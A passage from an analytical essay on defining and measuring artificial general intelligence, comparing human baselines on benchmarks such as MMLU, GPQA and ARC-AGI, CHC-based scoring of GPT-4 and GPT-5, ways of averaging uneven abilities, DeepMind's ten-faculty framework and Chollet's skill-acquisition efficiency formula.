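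Real abilities are positively correlated, as Cattell and his successors found, so the true shares would be higher. But the calculation shows that the shares depend heavily on what "most" means, and few people are at least average at nearly everything.

### Jobs and economic work

OpenAI's standard is outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match this to their Exceptional level, two levels above the one where they place most other definitions. In 2005, before OpenAI existed, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that systems with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks that people are paid for. Goldfeder and colleagues also quote his remark.

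Pay is an attractive criterion because it is independent evidence that somebody finds a task worth doing. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. They add that the law or public opinion might keep a system out of a job it could do, so AGI could exist without showing up in economic statistics. They would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anybody has deployed it.

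Under a simpler definition, a system is AGI if it can do more than half of all jobs. The result then depends on whether we count workers or occupations. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and two of them, shop work and driving, together employ 60% of workers. A machine that can do only those two can do 60% of jobs by the first count but only 20% by the second.

Whether the machine may train first matters just as much. Many common jobs, such as cashier and assembly-line worker, take weeks to learn, so one adaptable person could do a large share of the world's jobs, though only one at a time. Very few people could do half the occupations in a government classification, even after years of training. Some people could therefore meet a job-share definition that counts workers and allows training, but a definition that counts occupations and allows no training requires something close to the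 combined skills of many experts.

### The people who took the tests

MMLU has two human baselines, one measured and one estimated. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, scored 34.5%, while random guessing would have scored 25%. No group of experts sat the exam, so the often-quoted expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. The paper used the accuracy of candidates at the 95th percentile in real examinations where it was available, such as about 87% for US medical licensing, and an educated guess where it was not. Models that passed 90% in 2024 therefore exceeded the estimated score of a composite of candidates who did better than 95% of their peers.

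In GPQA, specialists who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, answered 65% of the questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. The specialists' score combines results from people in different fields, each of whom answered questions only in their own.

The audits of HLE allow a rough estimate of what a composite expert would score. Experts disagreed with the official answers to about 15% of the public questions, so a composite of those experts would score at most about 85%. Specialists who had to answer the questions themselves would probably do worse, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it.

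Specialist knowledge should not matter in the ARC-AGI tests. The first two versions consist of puzzles with coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. For years the main human result on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 came from two people, who scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of reliable human data as a limitation of the first version and associates scores above 97% with people at the higher end of the intelligence range.

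In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary adults on the public puzzles. They recruited 1,729 people aged 18 to 77 through Mechanical Turk and paid each $10, with a possible bonus of $1. Most received five random puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit per puzzle. On the evaluation set, the harder of the two sets, the average success rate was 64.2%, and 47.8% on the first attempt.

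Individual scores varied widely around that average. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. About a quarter dropped out before finishing. If they had failed all their remaining puzzles, the average would have been 55.9%, and if they had solved them all, it would have been 68.9%.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person for ARC-AGI-2. Each 90-minute session paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle solved, or at least $77 an hour, compared with about $21 for the average participant in the evaluation part of H-ARC. The panel solved 66% of the grids they attempted in the final benchmark. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between success and a participant's occupation or experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles. They take this as a sign that the test measures general problem-solving, which is reasonable,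 although self-reported experience is a crude measure and they could easily have missed a weak link.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes trials with 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. Supervisors asked players to stop after 20 minutes on a game and ended the game at 30.

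| Benchmark | Average individual | Group or composite |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5% (crowdworkers) | 89.8% (estimated) |
| GPQA | 34% (skilled non-specialists) | 65% (specialists in their own fields) |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set | 64.2% | 98.8% of puzzles solved by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of grids attempted | 100% of puzzles solved by at least two people |
| ARC-AGI-3 | at least 20%, by the selection rule | 100% of games completed by at least two people |

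### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Ten people tried each candidate game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. A game that eight of the ten failed could therefore count as one that humans can solve. If only 30% of the public could complete a particular game, it would still have an 85% chance of qualifying. Many games had six or more successful players, however, so most are probably easier than the rule requires.

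Games that fell short of the requirement for human solvability went back to their developers for changes. The human figure for the finished benchmark was bound to be 100%, because the organisers would have revised or left out any game that lowered it. HLE's organisers instead removed questions that the models could answer. Both filters widen the initial gap between people and machines.

H-ARC shows the same difference between individuals and groups without this filter, because LeGris and colleagues used all 400 puzzles in the evaluation set. About ten people tried each puzzle. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one of them found the solution, but the average person solved 64.2%. Lucky guesses hardly affect these figures, since a test-taker has to produce an entire grid.

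The 100% figure shows that people can solve every task without special training, so none is broken or impossible. It doesn't show that one person could solve them all. Participants in the ARC-AGI-3 trials got through about nine games per session, and the benchmark has 135. A model's average over all the tasks should therefore be compared with the individual average, which is 66% on ARC-AGI-2.

That average may still understate what the typical participant could have solved with more time and a reward for persistence. A bonus for each solved task gives people a reason to abandon hard ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation excluded some sessions in which players had skipped quickly from game to game.

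Whether OpenAI's o3 model passed the human baseline on ARC-AGI-1 depends on whose scores set that baseline. In late 2024 a preview of o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of the puzzles, and 88% when it used far more computing power. Chollet and colleagues write that o3 passed "the nominal human baseline". Both scores are above the average of the crowdworkers in H-ARC, though this comparison assumes that the hidden puzzles were about as hard as the public ones the crowdworkers tried. Both are below the scores of the two early testers who had tried the hidden puzzles.

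ARC-AGI-3 also compares how many moves people and machines need, and its human baseline again comes from a group. For each level of a game, the organisers take the median number of moves among the players who completed it, using the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. Different people can set the baseline on different levels, so the "human" in this comparison is a composite of successful players, though a more typical one than a composite of the fastest would be.

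### Whether general intelligence requires a pooled standard

One argument against requiring a machine to match a composite expert is that people are generally intelligent, yet no person meets that requirement. Morris and colleagues rely on the same premise when they allow an AGI to fail some tasks, noting that individual humans are also better at some tasks than others.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a machine could be generally intelligent without matching the composite. It doesn't settle whether a machine that did match the composite would have to be generally intelligent. It also assumes that human intelligence is general, which LeCun and his co-authors reject.

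Defenders of the pooled standard can reply that a machine, unlike a person, can do many jobs at once. A hospital, a law firm and a school would hire different people but can all use the same model, so the relevant comparison for each is with the person it would otherwise employ. In the example of the ten experts, the machine that scores 60% in every field beats each expert overall, but an employer with a vacancy in any of the ten fields would prefer the specialist. The machine is more useful to someone without access to the right specialist, because it scores 60% where an expert from another field would score 20%.

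This is a good reason to use specialists as the standard for judging which work a machine could take over, but not a reason to define general intelligence as their combined ability. Chen argues that a definition can suit one purpose better than another, and Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction when they leave economic measurement to other work.

Another reply is that the range of human expertise shows what a single person could learn. The chemist in the example could have studied law instead, and still might. On this view, her generality includes her ability to learn the nine fields she never studied, so a machine with only her present knowledge would not match it.

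The reply is right that the individual's 27% leaves out the ability to learn, but this supports a different test from the one the reply is meant to defend. If the chemist is general because she could learn law, a machine should get credit for being able to learn law, whether or not it already knows any. A composite expert's exam would fail a machine that could master any of the ten fields in a week but had studied only one. A model that cannot learn after its release does need all its knowledge in advance, but only because of that limitation. Morris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds, arguing that a system must be able to learn new skills because developers cannot prepare it for every possible use.

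### Whether people are general at all

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is specialised, so matching it cannot make a machine general. They therefore reject all human standards for general intelligence, regardless of whose ability sets them.

They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many things, from planning a journey to recognising a face. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, including medicine, plumbing and chess. In their view both reasons are circular, because anyone who measures generality by the range of things humans do will find that humans are general. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, and what feels easy or hard to us reflects that history. Chess seems harder than walking, but engineers found it much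 easier to automate.

Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player in history, as their main example. He represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, yet ordinary computer programs play far better. The researchers conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They say people think of themselves as general because people can't see what they are unable to do.

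This leads them to reject most existing definitions of AGI. In their view, a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They judge the definitions of Hassabis and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent, because both call a human range of abilities general. They consider OpenAI's impossible to assess, because a tester would have to keep adding new kinds of work. They reject definitions that cover every problem as infeasible, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every problem.

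Hassabis and Elon Musk had already answered an earlier version of the argument. They said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis makes a weaker claim about people, that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. He says a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

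Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have limited time, memory and attention. Even if the brain is a kind of Turing machine, which they doubt, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems within those limits.

Hassabis's idealisation, which sets aside limits on resources, cannot settle whether people are generally intelligent. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, but nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. People differ from the laptop in that they learn unfamiliar tasks from modest amounts of experience, so the comparison has to include the resources they use.

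But their argument sets the bar for "general" too high. Generality can be a matter of degree. A person who can cook, argue, navigate a strange city and learn chess has a more general intelligence than a chess program, even if both can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The No Free Lunch theorem does not refute this, because it averages over every possible problem, including countless problems with no pattern to learn. One system can still be better than another at all the problems anyone will ever meet. Carlsen's case is also less one-sided than it looks, because people got around their own limits at chess by building the programs that beat him.

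Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to "exceed humans at anything important" that people do, and could also take on tasks beyond human ability. It need not know everything at the start, and it may specialise. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the researchers would also judge advances in AI by how reliably those advances produce new competence, rather than by how closely they resemble human behaviour.

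The proposal fits the chemist's case well, because it gives credit for what a system could learn. But its inventors' objection to OpenAI's definition also applies to their own, because "anything important" is at least as open-ended as "most economically valuable work". Even if a test measures the speed of learning, somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

The proposal also requires choosing a human standard. A system that learns chess to the level of a good club player in one afternoon plays better than most adults but far worse than Magnus Carlsen, so whether it has learned to "exceed humans" depends on which humans the tester compares it with.

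## Scoring machines on the range of human cognitive abilities

A tester who takes one educated adult as the standard still needs a list of what that adult can do. School subjects cover part of it, but the adult can also remember yesterday's conversation, follow a tune and find a face in a crowd, which exams in chemistry or law don't test. Psychologists have been classifying such abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers now use their work to score machines.

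### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges human abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits or hearing whether two words rhyme. The middle level contains the broad abilities, which include Cattell's fluid and crystallised abilities, working memory and visual processing. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. The psychologist John Carroll set out the three levels in 1993 in a survey of factor-analytic studies, and later researchers merged his scheme with Cattell and Horn's.

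A broad ability is a statistical grouping of skills. People who are good at mentally rotating shapes also tend to be good at solving mazes, and these two skills correlate more strongly with each other than either does with vocabulary. Psychologists therefore group both under visual processing.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed it, openly or not, in revisions since the late 1990s. Their co-author Kevin McGrew has written several of the standard accounts of the theory.

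### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* adapts ten abilities from CHC theory and gives each a maximum of 10 points. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
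| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a grid of figures | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story first read two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
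| Visual processing | Decide which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from 2025. In August 2026, the project website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In the paper, they had called a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

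### How a grader awards the points

The scale is a list of tasks that a person checks, with no fixed set of questions and no automatic marking. For some tasks a benchmark result is enough. A model that scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, earns both points for arithmetic unless the grader finds that it memorised the answers. For other tasks a benchmark result is only a minimum requirement, and for many the grader has a few examples and must use judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to publish their own estimates, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader was reasonable.

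Graders can replace a contaminated test with a fresh one, which keeps the scale usable for longer. But two careful graders can reach different totals. Until someone measures how closely graders agree, a gap of a few points between two models means little.

The points for knowledge are capped at a low level. Science is worth 2 points. A model earns one for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at school for university credit. It earns the other for a top grade in a second of these subjects, and a third adds nothing. This requirement is easier than the sample questions suggest. A model that could answer every science question in HLE would get the same 2 points as a very good school student.

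The tests of memory storage are stricter. The model receives new material, such as a 3,000-word story, the names and hobbies of some fictional people, or the steps of an invented cipher. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, the grader opens a new session with external tools switched off and asks about the material. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because neither could retain what it had learned between sessions.

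Both models also scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding invented answers, which is part of memory retrieval. One example question is about the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, and the model has to reply that there was no such campaign. To earn the points, a model must answer a set of short factual questions without searching the web and invent answers to fewer than 5% of them.

A few tasks are beyond most educated adults, so an unaided adult would probably score less than 100. Full marks for calculus require multivariable calculus, and one point is for generating short videos, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people usually need tools to turn a complicated mental image into a picture, whereas a model can produce one directly, but they keep the task as an indirect measure of imagination. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*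 criticises existing benchmarks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

### Knowledge and adaptability in GPT-5's score

General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 30 of the 100 points, and GPT-5 scored 29 of them. On-the-spot reasoning and memory storage, the abilities closest to adaptability, account for 20 points, and GPT-5 scored 7. The remaining five abilities account for 50 points, and GPT-5 scored 21.

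GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Of these, 11 came from the three knowledge abilities, 7 from on-the-spot reasoning, and 12 from tasks with images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not handle at all. Handling images and sound makes a system more versatile, but it does not show that the system learns new tasks any faster.

The item called "adaptation" is worth one point and uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The examiner says only whether each card is in the right place, and changes the rule without warning once the player has found it. A player who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point. GPT-5 did not earn it. Because the score is a count of errors, this item comes closer than any other to measuring how efficiently a system learns.

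One can object to grouping mathematics with knowledge, because nobody can solve an unfamiliar geometry problem by recall alone. Hendrycks and colleagues write that advanced mathematics also draws on reasoning on the spot, and they link their mathematics and deduction tasks to the same narrow ability in CHC theory. But the mathematics tests use standard types of problem, so developers can train a model on the methods in advance. They can do the same for some tests of on-the-spot reasoning, since graders use published benchmarks to test deduction and the understanding of other people's beliefs. For induction, or finding a rule, Hendrycks and colleagues instead keep two private sets of puzzles.

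The result does not depend on settling every case, as other ways of sorting the points show.

| How to sort the points | GPT-5 on knowledge | GPT-5 on adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics as knowledge; all on-the-spot reasoning and memory storage as adaptability | 29 of 30 (97%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| The same, but with mathematics as adaptability | 19 of 20 (95%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Mathematics as knowledge; only induction, card sorting and memory storage as adaptability | 29 of 30 (97%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

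GPT-5 does much better on knowledge under all three, although the size of the gap varies a great deal.

Memory storage also differs from the rest of the adaptability group. GPT-5 could often work out something new during a session but kept none of it afterwards, much like a person with severe amnesia who can solve a new puzzle but will not remember the method next week.

### How to combine uneven abilities

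GPT-5's total of 57 is an arithmetic mean. With each ability as a percentage of its 10 points, the calculation is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57%

This rule assumes full compensation, so GPT-5's perfect score in mathematics offsets its zero in memory storage.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

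Compensation is now proportional. Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing can make up for a zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these two rules as members of one family, the generalised means. For *n* scores *s*, the formula is

M(p) = ( (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

The lower the value of *p*, the more the weak scores count. Take a system with only two abilities, at 100% and 25%.

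| Value of p | Mean | Result for 100% and 25% | Assumption about compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 62.5% | Points in one ability fully replace points in another |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric | 50% | Gains and losses cancel in proportion |
| −1 | Harmonic | 40% | Strong abilities make up for little |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 25% | Strong abilities make up for nothing |

Fourati does not choose one value of *p*, but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

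coherence = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati's figures for GPT-5 average 58%, and the ten scores listed above give about 23%.

The case for a stricter rule is that abilities depend on one another. Fourati cites research on children in which limits on working memory and processing speed held back reasoning, and compares a mind to an engineered system that can do no more than its weakest part allows. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, comparing intelligence to an engine with defective parts and warning that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage. With nine perfect scores and one zero, such a system would have a coherence score of about 38%. Their own remedy is to publish all ten scores alongside the total.

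Averaging over *p* still requires an assumption, because it gives every degree of compensation between −1 and 1 the same weight, and no experiment shows that this is the right range. Fourati defends it as a compromise, since the arithmetic mean can hide a complete failure and the minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves.

The measure also reacts strongly to small changes near zero. The formula is undefined when a score is zero and *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. This substitution gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, although the true value is 0. If GPT-5 had scored 1% instead of 0 on memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have jumped from about 23% to about 36%. Perfect marks in on-the-spot reasoning would have added only about one point to the coherence score, even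 though that seems a much greater advance than a 1% score on memory storage.

Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability, where many items earn either one point or none. This lowers GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning from 70% to 19%. Under the same rule, an adult who was perfect at every auditory task except keeping a beat would drop from 90% to 25% on auditory ability. Strict rules suit abilities that a system cannot do without, and rhythm is not obviously one of them.

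As evidence for the measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% is to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2 (10% or 18%, depending on the version). This is weak support, because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and easier ones could have produced a score near 58%.

The choice of mean does not affect which systems count as AGI on this scale. A system with ten perfect scores gets 100% under every mean, and any other system gets less. The choice affects only how close to AGI an imperfect system is rated, which is what people usually want to know when they quote the score.

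### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties, eight basic ones and two that combine the others. It has no total score.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
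| Learning | Acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Keeping information and finding it again |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching approach |
| Problem solving (combined) | Finding solutions in particular fields |
| Social cognition (combined) | Interpreting other people and responding to them |

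Knowledge has a much smaller place here than in *A Definition of AGI*. Facts about law, medicine or history are one part of memory, and neither mathematics nor literacy is a separate faculty. Learning is a full faculty, with six kinds: forming concepts, linking things that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, learning by watching, learning by practice, and learning languages. The researchers add that current systems learn mostly during training or within a single session, and that a robust system should also retain what it learns over time.

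They say a system fails to learn if it can recall old facts but cannot update them, and fails to remember if it takes in a new fact but later loses it. They admit that testers may struggle to tell these failures apart.

Under the proposal, testers first give a system many private tasks for each of ten faculties, in varied formats, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. These percentages form the system's cognitive profile.

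The paper describes three possible profiles. A system below the human median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half the human sample in each, and would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, although the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions. Even the second profile would be rare among people, since few are above average at everything.

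A profile with a separate score for each faculty prevents strength in mathematics from hiding an absence of memory, but strengths can still hide weaknesses within a faculty, because testers have to combine many tasks into one score. If they average the six kinds of learning, for example, a system that learns well from instruction could make up for being unable to learn by practice. The researchers mention a more sophisticated option, a statistical model that estimates ability from which tasks a system passes and how difficult they are. They also want each score to include a margin of uncertainty, partly because the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

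All the profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* belong to imaginary systems, because many of the tests did not exist yet. Google DeepMind launched the paper together with a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the prizes totaled $200,000.

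A test called GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer, Eros Innovation. GAUGE checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The winners tried it on eight models, but the press release includes no scores. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an entrant describes the thinking behind a benchmark that won a prize for executive functions.

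The competition has therefore produced new tests, but these announcements do not provide a profile of any real system against the planned human sample. Google DeepMind's later benchmark, a set of 544 simple prompts from Kelly and colleagues, measures reliability and does not provide such a profile either.

### Whether human abilities are the right parts for a machine

*A Definition of AGI* rests on CHC theory, which some psychologists dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two critical discussions from 2019, Canivez and Youngstrom's *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* and Wasserman's *Deconstructing CHC*, but do not answer the objections.

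Researchers have long disagreed about *g* itself, which Carroll put at the top of his hierarchy of abilities and Horn rejected. Test scores alone cannot always settle such a dispute, because different sets of factors can predict the same correlations. In this invented example, two sets of factors predict the same correlations among four tests.

| Test | First account: verbal ability | First account: spatial ability | Second account: general ability | Second account: verbal versus spatial leaning |
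|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Mental rotation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.28 |
| Mazes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.71 | −0.28 |

The numbers are loadings. When an account has two unrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. In the first account, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and vocabulary and mazes at 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second account gives the same two correlations, apart from rounding. So one psychologist could conclude that people have two separate abilities, and another that they have general intelligence and a leaning towards words or shapes. To choose between these conclusions, psychologists need other evidence, such as how abilities develop with age or how brain injuries affect them.

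Defenders of CHC theory can point to the very large number of studies behind it and to its wide use in testing. Its wide use is weaker evidence than it seems, because if publishers design their tests to measure the CHC abilities, the results will tend to show those abilities.

Even a perfect theory of how people differ in ability might be the wrong way to divide up a machine's abilities. Factor analysis detects an ability only if people differ in it. Nearly every healthy adult can remember in the evening what they had for breakfast, so a test of this would show almost no differences between people and contribute to no factor, yet a machine may lack this kind of memory. Test designers can include harder memory tasks on which people do differ, as the CHC batteries do, but some abilities that people share may have no such harder version.

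A machine's performance can also be uneven within what is a single broad ability in people. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all 4 points for transcribing speech and 2 of the 3 for its voice, but none for distinguishing the sounds within words, for rhythm or for judging music. In working memory, it earned full marks for text but none for sound. Its overall score of 60% on auditory processing is therefore a poor description of which auditory tasks GPT-5 could do, although one model's scores cannot show how abilities relate across machines in general.

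Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They give all ten abilities equal weight to express their uncertainty, and they say that other weightings could be reasonable. They don't give on-the-spot reasoning extra weight because, although tests of it strongly predict people's performance on other cognitive tests, the same may not be true of AI systems.

This reply is sensible, but it limits what CHC theory contributes. If the relations between human abilities may not hold in machines, the theory cannot show that a machine has these ten parts or that each should count for 10 points. It can still provide a checklist of human abilities, which a definition that compares machines with an educated adult needs. For example, a machine that cannot remember what happened yesterday lacks an ability the adult has, regardless of how its other abilities are related.

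*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the more modest claim from the start. It offers a practical starting point drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. The researchers expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines, and note that machines have abilities people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing or hearing it. Their list differs a good deal from the one based on CHC theory. For instance, the CHC list gives speed 10 points, while theirs leaves it out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both lists come from research on people, which evidently allows more than one way to divide the mind.

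### Giving human tests to machines

A test that works well for people can measure something else in a machine. Repeating a short list of words is a fair test of human working memory because people can hold only a few items in mind. A language model has the whole list in its input, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned full marks for working memory with text. Hendrycks and colleagues note that improvements in handling long texts appear in the reading score instead.

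Contamination is a particular risk with psychological tests because many are decades old and widely discussed online. A person new to the card-sorting test has to discover that the rule changes, but a model may have been trained on text that describes the change. Hendrycks and colleagues tell graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. Rephrasing protects against memorised answers better than against a memorised strategy, because the card-sorting rule changes however the instructions are worded.

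The two groups disagree most clearly about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for the memory tests. They describe web search and very long inputs as "capability contortions", or ways of using a strength to make up for a missing ability. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's input every morning, but this takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for work that builds up over weeks. They would prefer a memory that changes the model itself, perhaps through a small add-on that adjusts its weights, the numbers it learns in training.

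Google DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Its researchers argue that outsiders often cannot separate a model from the software around it, and that testing the model alone would provide little information about the product people use. They concede that this makes intelligence depend partly on that software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

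The difference could decide the 10 points for memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. If a harness saved notes after every conversation and gave them to the model the next day, Google DeepMind's approach would credit the system with what it could recall from the notes, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would probably see them as another workaround. But Google DeepMind also wants people to have the same tools as the machine, so the human test-takers would need notebooks. Almost anyone with a notebook can reproduce a phone number after two days, so the test would no longer distinguish a good memory from a bad one.

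## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

*A Definition of AGI* gives one point out of 100 to the item that comes closest to measuring how efficiently a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Suppose Anna and Ben reach the same chess rating, Anna after one year of practice and Ben after ten. They are equally skilled, but by this definition Anna is more intelligent if they started with the same knowledge and practised the same amount each year.

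Chollet proposes this definition to help researchers build adaptable systems and compare them fairly with people. He does not claim that it is the one true definition.

### Scope, priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

The scope is the set of tasks on which a tester compares systems. Chollet thinks intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope, as with physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but would not survive on Venus. The tester also decides how much each task matters, so part of the definition is openly subjective. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would value tasks that matter to people and ignore the rest.

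Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts a task, whether learned or built in. Only knowledge relevant to the task counts, so adding an encyclopaedia of birds to a chess program would hardly change its priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant information that a system receives during training and has not already absorbed. A fast learner that gets everything it needs from ten examples gains no experience from another 90 of the same kind, while all 100 count for a slow learner that needs them.

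Generalisation difficulty is how far a system has to go beyond its training to succeed. Chollet illustrates it with a program that learns to label numbers as true or false. In the training data, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true". The test uses −0.1, which is also true, so the rule fails. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would succeed, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. Storing the examples makes the program longer without any benefit during training, but it prepares the system for cases it has not seen. If the simplest rule from training also passes the test, the generalisation difficulty is zero.

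### The formula

Chollet measures all this with algorithmic complexity, written H, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given output. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest program usually has to contain the whole string. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it can use b. If b contains everything needed to produce a, this length is close to zero.

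Let S be the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard, R the shortest program that performs perfectly in training, and M the system before training. Then

priors: P = [H(S) − H(S | M)] / H(S)

generalisation difficulty: GD = H(S | R, M) / H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the system has at the start. GD is the share that R and M together do not contain. Chollet's text describes GD as the share that training explains, but his formula gives the share it leaves unexplained.

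For experience, let M(t) be the system at step t of its training and D(t) the data it receives at that step:

experience: E = sum over all steps of [H(S | M(t)) − H(S | M(t), D(t))] / H(S)

Each term measures how much a perfect learner in the system's current state could have learned about the solution from the new data. A slow learner takes in only part of this information, so whatever it misses counts again when it comes up later.

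The intelligence of the system is then

I = average over tasks in the scope of { ω × θ × sum over C of [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ] }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Intelligence of the system over the chosen scope |
| θ | Level of skill at which the task counts as solved |
| ω | Value the tester places on reaching that level |
| C | One possible course of training that brings the system to that level |
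| p(C) | Probability that training takes that course |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty |
| P | Priors |
| E | Experience |

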